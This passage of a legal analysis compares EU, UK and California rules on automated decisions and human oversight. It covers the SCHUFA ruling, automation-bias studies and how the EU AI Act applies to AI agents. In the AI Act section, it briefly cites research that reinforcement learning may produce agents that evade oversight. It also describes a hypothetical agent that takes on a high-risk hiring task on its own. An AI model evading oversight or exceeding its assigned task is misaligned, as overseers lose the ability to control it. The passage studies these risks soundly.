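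The court reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

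LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review has two legal roles. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, but the law can also require the organisation to provide review. If a recruiter properly reviews every rejection, Article 22 does not require the employer to offer human review afterwards, although other data protection duties still apply.

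### What one signature can do

Suppose a retailer receives 600 applications for warehouse jobs, and its software recommends rejecting 300 of them. If the software emails the rejections by itself, Article 22 applies. If a recruiter first confirms the whole list with one click, the retailer can argue that the rejections are not based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22 does not specify how much the recruiter must do. On the most literal reading, her click is enough, and the applicants lose all the protection described above.

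Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 reject this reading. They state that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight should be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This is sensible, since otherwise any organisation could avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign off on automated decisions. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a rejected applicant may see only an email with a recruiter's name at the bottom, with no easy way to find out whether the recruiter opened her file.

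### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It calculates a person's score, such as the probability that they will repay a loan, from the past behaviour of a group of people with similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

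If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA did not owe OQ an explanation under Article 22. The lender might have owed her an explanation but could not have given it, because lenders generally don't know how the score is calculated. The CJEU considered this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which satisfied the condition on automated processing. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog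 (2023), a site on constitutional law, says the doubtful step is classifying the score as a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave.

The SCHUFA judgment lets a court examine whether a person took part in calculating the credit score, not only whether a person took part in refusing the loan. A loan officer who signs the refusal has not taken part in calculating the score. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Boardman explains that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The credit agency SCHUFA therefore needs one of the article's three exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about whether national law provided a valid one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

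The legal status of a score now depends on what somebody else does with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who have that score, and the other also studies payslips and savings and refuses 55. The score is probably a decision at the first bank and may not be at the second, although SCHUFA calculated it in the same way and may not know either bank's refusal rate. The judgment sets no threshold for that rate. A high rate also doesn't establish whether loan officers relied on the score, because officers who examined every file carefully might still agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

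It is less clear whether the CJEU's judgment in SCHUFA helps the retailer's applicants. The court was concerned about a three-party case in which the party that made the decision could not explain the score. A retailer that runs its own software is not in that position, so it could argue that its internal ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision. An applicant could reply that the court's broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on who runs the software. Her argument fits the wording better, but SCHUFA did not settle the point.

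### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The proposal would keep the word "solely", so it would not resolve how much a reviewer has to do. It mainly concerns the exception for contracts. Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then more easily justify refusing loans by machine. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

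An early compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, deleted the amendment. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 21 May 2026, according to Barczentewicz, a new compromise had brought the amendment back but restored the wording "right not to be subject". The new text moved the point about contracts to a recital, which guides interpretation but is not an operative rule, and asked the board of EU data protection authorities to specify criteria for profiling decisions.

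The Council announced its negotiating position on the package on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done four days later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, also describes the talks as waiting for Parliament. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording in December 2026.

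### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The recruiter's single click on 300 rejections is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

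Parliament made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid but weakened the protection they give. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, for decisions made from 5 February 2026. The retailer no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software reject people. It must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the change removes people's existing right for every decision that doesn't use such data.

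The Act does not define "meaningful". The Secretary of State may make regulations, which Parliament must approve, specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. This power lets the law adapt to new kinds of software, but a minister could also use it to approve a weak form of review. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

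Different tests apply to the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the definition if an analyst could have opened the file but never did. For a retailer, the test in the same section of the Act depends on the quality of the human contribution.

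### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Under the definition quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the reviewer fails any of these requirements, the technology is covered.

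An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency, published in March 2024, would also have covered software that scores a person if a human reviewer uses the score "as a primary factor" in a significant decision (CPPA, 2024). Faegre Drinker reports that the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. California's rule therefore excludes much of what the CJEU covered in SCHUFA, where the court based its ruling on a lender's heavy reliance on a score.

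The CPPA also deleted its references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed, because the rules cover any technology that replaces human decision-making in this way, whatever a company calls it.

The regulations apply only to for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds listed by National Law Review: annual revenue above $25 million; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 Californian consumers or households; or earning at least half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. When a covered business uses the technology for a significant decision, such as hiring, it must tell people, and may have to explain the decision and let them opt out. In many cases it can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who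 has the authority to overturn the decision. According to the *CCPA & Automated Decision-Making Guide*, the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to make existing systems comply.

### One recruiter under three laws

The retailer could arrange its recruiter's work in several ways. The table shows whether each law would probably treat the resulting rejections as automated, assuming the law covers the retailer.

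| What the recruiter does | EU, Article 22 | UK, Article 22A | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the software sends the rejections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirms the list without opening any files | Yes under the guidelines, though the wording leaves room for dispute | Yes | Yes, because she analysed nothing |
| Reads each file but has to follow the ranking | Yes under the guidelines | Probably | Yes, because she has no authority |
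| Reads each file and may change the result, but usually follows the ranking | Perhaps, if the ranking itself is a decision | Uncertain, because profiling weighs against her | No |

The last recruiter is the hardest case. In California, her knowledge, analysis and authority exempt the software from the rules, even if she agrees with it 99 times out of 100. A British court would have to weigh the ranking's influence against her own work. An EU court might ignore her role and examine the ranking. California's approach is the easiest for an employer to apply, but it assumes that a qualified person who reads the file will notice when the software is wrong.

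### Whether overseers catch errors

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace it to technical, psychological, social and normative factors that can interact, which makes it hard to combat. It long predates today's AI, and researchers documented it early in aviation. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight now mentions it by name.

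Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced group was right only 46% of the time. The sample was small, especially for the most experienced group, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so the figures may not hold in a clinic.

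*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment on hiring and lending, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between candidates using recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

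These professionals could reject any recommendation, but discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If software ranks a man slightly above a woman with similar qualifications, the reviewer may find nothing wrong with that choice. Seeing the pattern requires comparing hundreds of choices, which a person approving them one at a time doesn't do.

Not every experiment finds automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless cite this paper when they list public administration among the fields in which researchers have demonstrated automation bias. In the second experiment, participants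 were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more alert.

The Dutch results are good evidence that officials do not trust algorithms blindly, but they do not show that officials catch errors, because a person may defer just as readily to a mistaken colleague. A law that relies on review has much the same problem whether reviewers trust computers too much or advice in general. The results do suggest that awareness and context can change how reviewers behave, so poor oversight is not inevitable.

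Automation bias is also hard to prove in an individual case. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can identify the correct, unbiased outcome. A later biopsy may reveal a radiologist's mistake, but a retailer that rejects an applicant never learns how that person would have performed.

### Green's and Elish's objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can answer concerns about a doubtful system by promising that a human will check it, without showing that the system should be used. Green proposes that the agency first justify the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review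 and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

His evidence counts most against review before a decision, when the reviewer sees the software's answer and has little reason to doubt it. A person who contests a decision afterwards can supply new information. If a welfare agency has counted a man's income twice, he can bring his payslips, and an official can see the mistake without understanding the algorithm. Many of the people who received erroneous notices under Australia's Robo-debt program could have benefited from an official who could consider such evidence. This is a reason to keep the right to human intervention even if routine sign-offs achieve little. The right does not help people who never learn that software was involved or who lack the energy to complain.

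Humans may also be involved in a decision for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list several roles a person can play, including explaining a decision and treating the people affected with dignity. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a human to hear her, even if the outcome is the same. But a recruiter who confirms a list without reading it neither improves its accuracy nor treats the candidates with dignity.

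In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human in an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The Tempe crash also fits, since prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

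A defender of individual responsibility could point out that, according to the police, the Tempe driver was probably watching a television show, and could argue that fewer people will pay attention if nobody is answerable for it. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer had a real chance to prevent the harm, but less so when her employer set a pace that made careful review impossible. The GDPR partly avoids the problem Elish describes because its duties fall on the controller, not on the employee who reviews the decision, but the retailer could still discipline the recruiter for missing a mistake that it gave her no time to find.

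### What a nominal reviewer lacks

If the recruiter with 300 rejections to confirm has four hours, she can spend 48 seconds on each. That may be enough to read a short application, but not to compare it with those of the candidates the software preferred. If the screen shows only a score, she also lacks the information to disagree with it. If her manager asks for a written justification whenever she departs from the ranking, but never when she follows it, she has little practical authority to depart from it. She also needs to know how to judge applicants and interpret the software's output. These skills may decline the longer she does the job, since the European Parliament warned in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people who rely on such systems miss opportunities to refine their skills.

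A lack of competence, information, authority or time can make the other three useless. An experienced recruiter with full authority can do little in 48 seconds, and unlimited time does not help someone who must follow the ranking. California's requirements cover competence, information and authority but do not mention time, although a regulator could argue that nobody "analyses" a file in a few seconds. LOTI and Shoosmiths want review to be "timely, meaningful, and competent", but "timely" concerns when the review happens, not how long the reviewer has. Britain's broader wording could cover all four if the guidance and the courts read it that way.

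The experiments suggest that even these four conditions may not be enough. The most experienced radiologists had the competence, the images and the freedom to disagree, yet they followed many of the wrong suggestions. An employer could test its reviewers by mixing some files with known mistakes into their usual files and counting how many they catch. If they catch 3 out of 20, their signatures are poor evidence of meaningful involvement, however well qualified the reviewers are. None of the three laws expressly requires such a test.

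## How the EU AI Act ties oversight to purpose

The EU AI Act of 2024 bases human oversight duties on what a system is for. Software intended for screening job applicants must allow for human oversight whether a recruiter reads every file or none. What the recruiter does with the software's recommendations makes almost no difference under the Act, though it can change the employer's position under Article 22 of the GDPR. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must supply those people.

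### Where autonomy appears in the Act

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A recital explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Commission's guidelines on the definition, issued in February 2025 according to PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems*, exclude only systems designed to work with full manual human involvement. A program that waits for a clerk to enter data and then produces a recommendation by itself therefore meets the autonomy part of the definition.

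This part of the definition therefore excludes very little. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that it covers an agent that asks for confirmation before every action and one that never asks. The requirement that a system infer its outputs excludes more software. A recital leaves out programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a program like Robo-debt could fall outside the Act even if it sent debt notices that no official had seen.

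| Provision | What autonomy does there | Effect on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | Helps to define an AI system | None by itself |
| Article 7(2) | Is one of 11 factors the Commission considers before adding a use to the high-risk list | Article 14 applies only if the Commission adds the use |
| Article 14(3) | Helps to determine how much oversight a high-risk system needs | Adjusts a duty that already applies |
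| Annex XIII | Can help to classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk | None under Article 14, though the model's provider must manage its risks |

When the Commission considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Article 7(2) requires it to take into account how far the system acts autonomously and whether a human can override it. *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission add a use only if it falls within eight areas the Act already lists and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. An agent that spends its user's money on holidays without asking is outside all eight areas, so the Commission could not add it under this power, however autonomous it became.

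The Act comes closest to a capability test in its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. A model can be classified as posing systemic risk because of the computing power used to train it, or because the European Commission designates it. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the Commission's help desk, says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. Once a model is classified this way, its provider must assess and manage its risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities. But this duty does not require anyone to oversee a particular agent built on the model.

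### What makes a system high-risk

Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. Much medical software qualifies this way. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in the areas of biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within these areas count, such as evaluating job candidates or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

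In both cases, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider applies this test of intent to its own product under the supervision of national authorities. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but Article 14 still requires the oversight of a high-risk system to address it.

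The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these rules. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared in May and the consultation ran until 23 July.

In the draft, the European Commission states that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether Annex III covers it. The Commission warns that a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. For example, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is still high-risk even if the recruiters may override any ranking. Under US device law, by contrast, software can escape regulation if a doctor can review its advice.

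### Exceptions for minor tasks

Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that have a use listed in Annex III but do not materially influence a decision. The system must be intended for at least one of these tasks:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
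- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files

Under the draft guidelines, a system can do very little before it loses the exemption. Software that sorts the papers in a visa application into folders for identity documents and travel plans can qualify. It no longer qualifies if it labels some of those papers "less useful", because that judgement may affect the outcome. A program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description can also qualify, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself.

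A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if its task is minor. This applies even if the decision is about other people. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise qualify for the exemption for detecting decision patterns, but it doesn't because it profiles the recruiters.

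The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. This check would be weak if a provider could split one high-risk system into several exempt parts. Suppose one agent extracts work histories from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third writes the shortlist. The Commission would classify the three together, because their joint output influences who gets an interview. A procedural part keeps its exemption only if it is separable and its outputs do not materially influence the decision.

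### What Article 14 requires of the provider

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, which reproduces the full provision, lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

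- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

The Act's oversight rules do not generally require a person to confirm each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough. But greater autonomy can make confirmation necessary in practice. If software only ranks applicants, a recruiter can disregard the ranking before anyone is affected. If an agent also emails the rejections, a stop button cannot recall those already sent. The provider might then have to make the agent wait for approval before sending anything, because the recruiter would otherwise have no effective way to override it.

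Article 14 expressly requires people to confirm results for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that identify people in a crowd by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium could not turn him away on that basis after only one guard had checked the match. Separate checks matter because a second guard who knows the first guard's answer may just agree with it.

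EU or national lawmakers can remove the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A mistaken identification in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the strongest form of oversight in Article 14 from some of the most serious uses of identification systems.

Nannini and colleagues identify two problems that are harder to solve for agents. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, may produce an agent that evades oversight. An agent's behaviour can also drift after release as it accumulates memory and adapts to feedback. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This applies to an agent that screens job applicants, which is high-risk, but not to an equally unpredictable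 agent outside that category.

### What the deployer must do

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

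Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them, so a rejected applicant learns that AI was involved.

These qualities are similar to those in California's test for human involvement, but under the AI Act a qualified reviewer does not exempt the software from the rules, and a deployer that fails to appoint one is in breach. Article 26 does not mention time, but a regulator could read "support" to include it, since a recruiter with only 48 seconds for each application has little support.

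These duties do not apply to people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A father who asks an agent to choose a babysitter does not have to appoint a trained overseer, even though the agent may evaluate the candidates just as a company's software would.

### The postponed dates

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in Annex III, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities and in the technical standards providers are supposed to follow. They did not change the substance of the two articles. The regulation is separate from the pending proposal to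 amend Article 22 of the GDPR.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the oversight duties as long as it did not significantly change the design. This will be harder for the maker of an agent that needs frequent updates, but the regulation does not specify how large an update must be to count as significant.

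The regulation also moved machinery to a list of products that most of the Act does not directly apply to, so Article 14 will not directly govern an AI safety component in an industrial robot. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether the Act already covers agents

The European Commission says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover AI agents, which are not a separate category, though it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues agree about the definitions. They think legislators deliberately chose to regulate systems by what they do, so that the Act would not need amending whenever engineers built them differently. The July regulation added "Agentic AI" to an annex of technology codes, but this only helps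 to describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to assess.

An agent is almost certainly an AI system, but that alone brings only a few duties. The provider must not sell a system that manipulates people in prohibited ways, and since August 2026 it has had to meet transparency rules if the agent is intended to interact with people or generate content. The duty of human oversight depends on what the agent is used for. Nannini and colleagues map nine kinds of agent to the laws that apply to each. A recruitment agent is high-risk. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software is mainly subject to the transparency rules, plus cybersecurity law if its code goes into certain products. Running for hours without approval does not make it high-risk.

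Critics of the Act argue that it assumes a fixed product with stable risk and a clear division between provider and deployer. These assumptions fit agents poorly because an agent can adapt, delegate work and use one tool after another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. If a provider sells an agent without declaring a purpose, one could argue that the agent is not intended for recruitment or any other use in Annex III.

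The European Commission rejects that argument in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. Under this reading, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its capabilities.

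A provider could object that the Act refers to the "specific context and conditions of use" it has specified, and that a provider who specified none cannot have intended all of them. The Court of Justice would have to decide. The Commission has the better argument when an advertisement offers help with "any office task", because recruitment is an office task and a provider should not benefit from being vague. Its argument is weaker when the materials describe only what the agent can do, such as browse websites and edit files.

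If the Commission's reading holds, an agent with no declared purpose will often be high-risk. But its provider can avoid that classification without changing the software, by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. The harder case for the Act is therefore an agent with a narrow declared purpose and much wider abilities.

The European Union's July regulation adds a ban to the Act, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if the system is intended to produce such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its capabilities or design make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. The provider of an image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban just by declaring an innocent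 purpose. The legislators did not extend this approach to human oversight.

### An agent that books travel and then screens applicants

Suppose the retailer with 600 applicants for its warehouse jobs already uses an AI agent to book travel for its managers. The agent finds flights, pays with a company card and rebooks after cancellations, all without a confirmation step. Annex III does not list travel booking, so if this is the agent's only intended purpose, Article 14 does not apply.

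In early 2028, the personnel department gives the same agent access to the applications. It tells the agent to choose 50 people for interviews and reject the other 550. The agent is no more autonomous than before, but it is now evaluating job candidates, which is a listed use. The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply, because the agent profiles applicants to rank them.

Who counts as the provider depends largely on how the maker described the agent. If the maker advertised it for any office task, the Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. The maker would be the provider and should have designed it for oversight before selling it. The retailer would be the deployer. The Act classifies the system rather than the task, so, read literally, it would require the retailer to appoint a trained overseer even when the agent is only booking flights.

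If the maker clearly excluded recruitment and other high-risk uses in all its materials, the agent was not high-risk when the retailer bought it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk is treated as the provider. The retailer would then have to ensure that software it did not write meets Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation and conformity assessment.

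The maker would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would normally have to give the retailer documentation, explain known failures and allow technical access for testing, but not if it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The retailer could then have all the provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them, so a sensible retailer that knows the rules would not use the agent for recruitment.

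A consultancy might instead set up the travel agent for recruitment and sell it to the retailer under the consultancy's own name. The consultancy would then be the provider, and the retailer would again be a deployer. This is better for applicants, since the consultancy at least knows how it configured the agent.

Article 25 is less clear when nobody has formally adopted a new purpose. If one employee pastes 20 CVs into the travel agent, the retailer could argue that this is misuse and that it has not modified the agent's purpose. If that is right, the agent never becomes high-risk, and neither the maker nor the retailer has an oversight duty under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect the applicants. A standing instruction to screen every application would be much harder to describe as misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify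 when misuse becomes a change of purpose.

An agent may also reach a high-risk use by itself. Suppose a manager tells it to get the shop repainted by Friday, and it finds 30 self-employed painters online, ranks them by work history and hires one. Annex III covers the selection of self-employed people, but the maker had excluded that use and the manager asked only for a painted shop. Arguably, the manager changed the agent's purpose, because someone had to choose a painter. That argument is less convincing when the need to choose a person arises many steps into a longer task.

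In its draft guidelines, the European Commission also distinguishes between evaluating a self-employed person and evaluating that person's offer, and only the first is high-risk. If the agent had compared the painters' prices and available dates, the task would probably have stayed outside Annex III. The manager may never learn whether the agent compared the painters or their offers.

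## One general-purpose agent under each definition

The travel agent changed its legal category once, when somebody gave it recruitment work, but an agent that runs a household may change its kind of work several times an hour. Suppose the teacher who connected an AI agent to her brokerage account now gives it the rest of her household business. The agent can browse the web, send email, pay with her card, buy and sell shares, request renewals of her prescriptions, and hand parts of a job to other agents.

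### How close this is to products on sale

OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September 2026, describing them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that a Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, and OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

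Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates for its user and keeps working after the user closes the app.

Both products have a confirmation step for purchases. Muse asks the user before sending an email or buying something. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves with her face or fingerprint, but OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

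Trading is the least realistic of the agent's powers. OpenAI let users link their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT in May but said the chatbot would not be able to execute transactions, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. The teacher's agent therefore trades through her broker's interface for software.

### The agent and twelve regimes

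The table shows how each regime would apply if the teacher lived in a place it covers. Her case doesn't involve weapons, so the two weapons rows cover a hypothetical army that uses the same general-purpose model to draft lists of targets for an officer to approve.

| Regime | Test | Unit | Human contribution that defeats the trigger | Who decides | Duty | Does it reach this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
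| SAE levels in California | Design intent | Driving feature | A driver who must supervise | Manufacturer, though the DMV may disagree | Permits for testing and deployment | No, it does not drive |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Design and capability | Vehicle | A person monitoring, ready to intervene at once | Secretary of State | A company answers for the driving | No, it does not drive |
| US weapons directive | Capability, with exemptions based on intended use | Weapon system | An operator selects the target or specific group | Defense Department | Senior review | No, if it only drafts the list |
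| UN text on weapons | Capability | Weapon and components operating together | People determine the specific target or group | Each state, if the text becomes binding | Control and human judgement | Doubtful, and not binding |
| US device law | Design intent | Software function | A health professional can review the basis | Maker, then the FDA | Device rules, sometimes including evidence before sale | Perhaps, if it gives her medical advice |
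| EU Rule 11 | Intended purpose and possible harm | Software product | None | Maker, then an independent body | Outside assessment from class IIa up | Only if its maker intends a medical use |
| MiFID II | Actual use | Each parameter of an order | A person determines every parameter | Firm, then its regulator | Testing, limits, live monitoring, kill function | Its orders fit, but she is not an investment firm |
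| US market access rule | Access to the market | Broker | None | SEC | Automatic checks on orders | Only through the broker |
| GDPR Article 22 | Actual use | Decision about a person | Review with authority to change the result, under the guidelines | Controller, then authorities and courts | A legal ground, plus human intervention on request | Rarely, because her use is private |
| UK data law | Actual use | Decision about a person | Meaningful involvement | Controller, then the regulator and courts | Notice, and human intervention on request | Rarely, because her use is private |
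| California privacy rules | Actual use | Significant decision by a business | A reviewer with knowledge, analysis and authority | Business, then the privacy agency | Notice, and often an opt-out or appeal | No, she is not a business |
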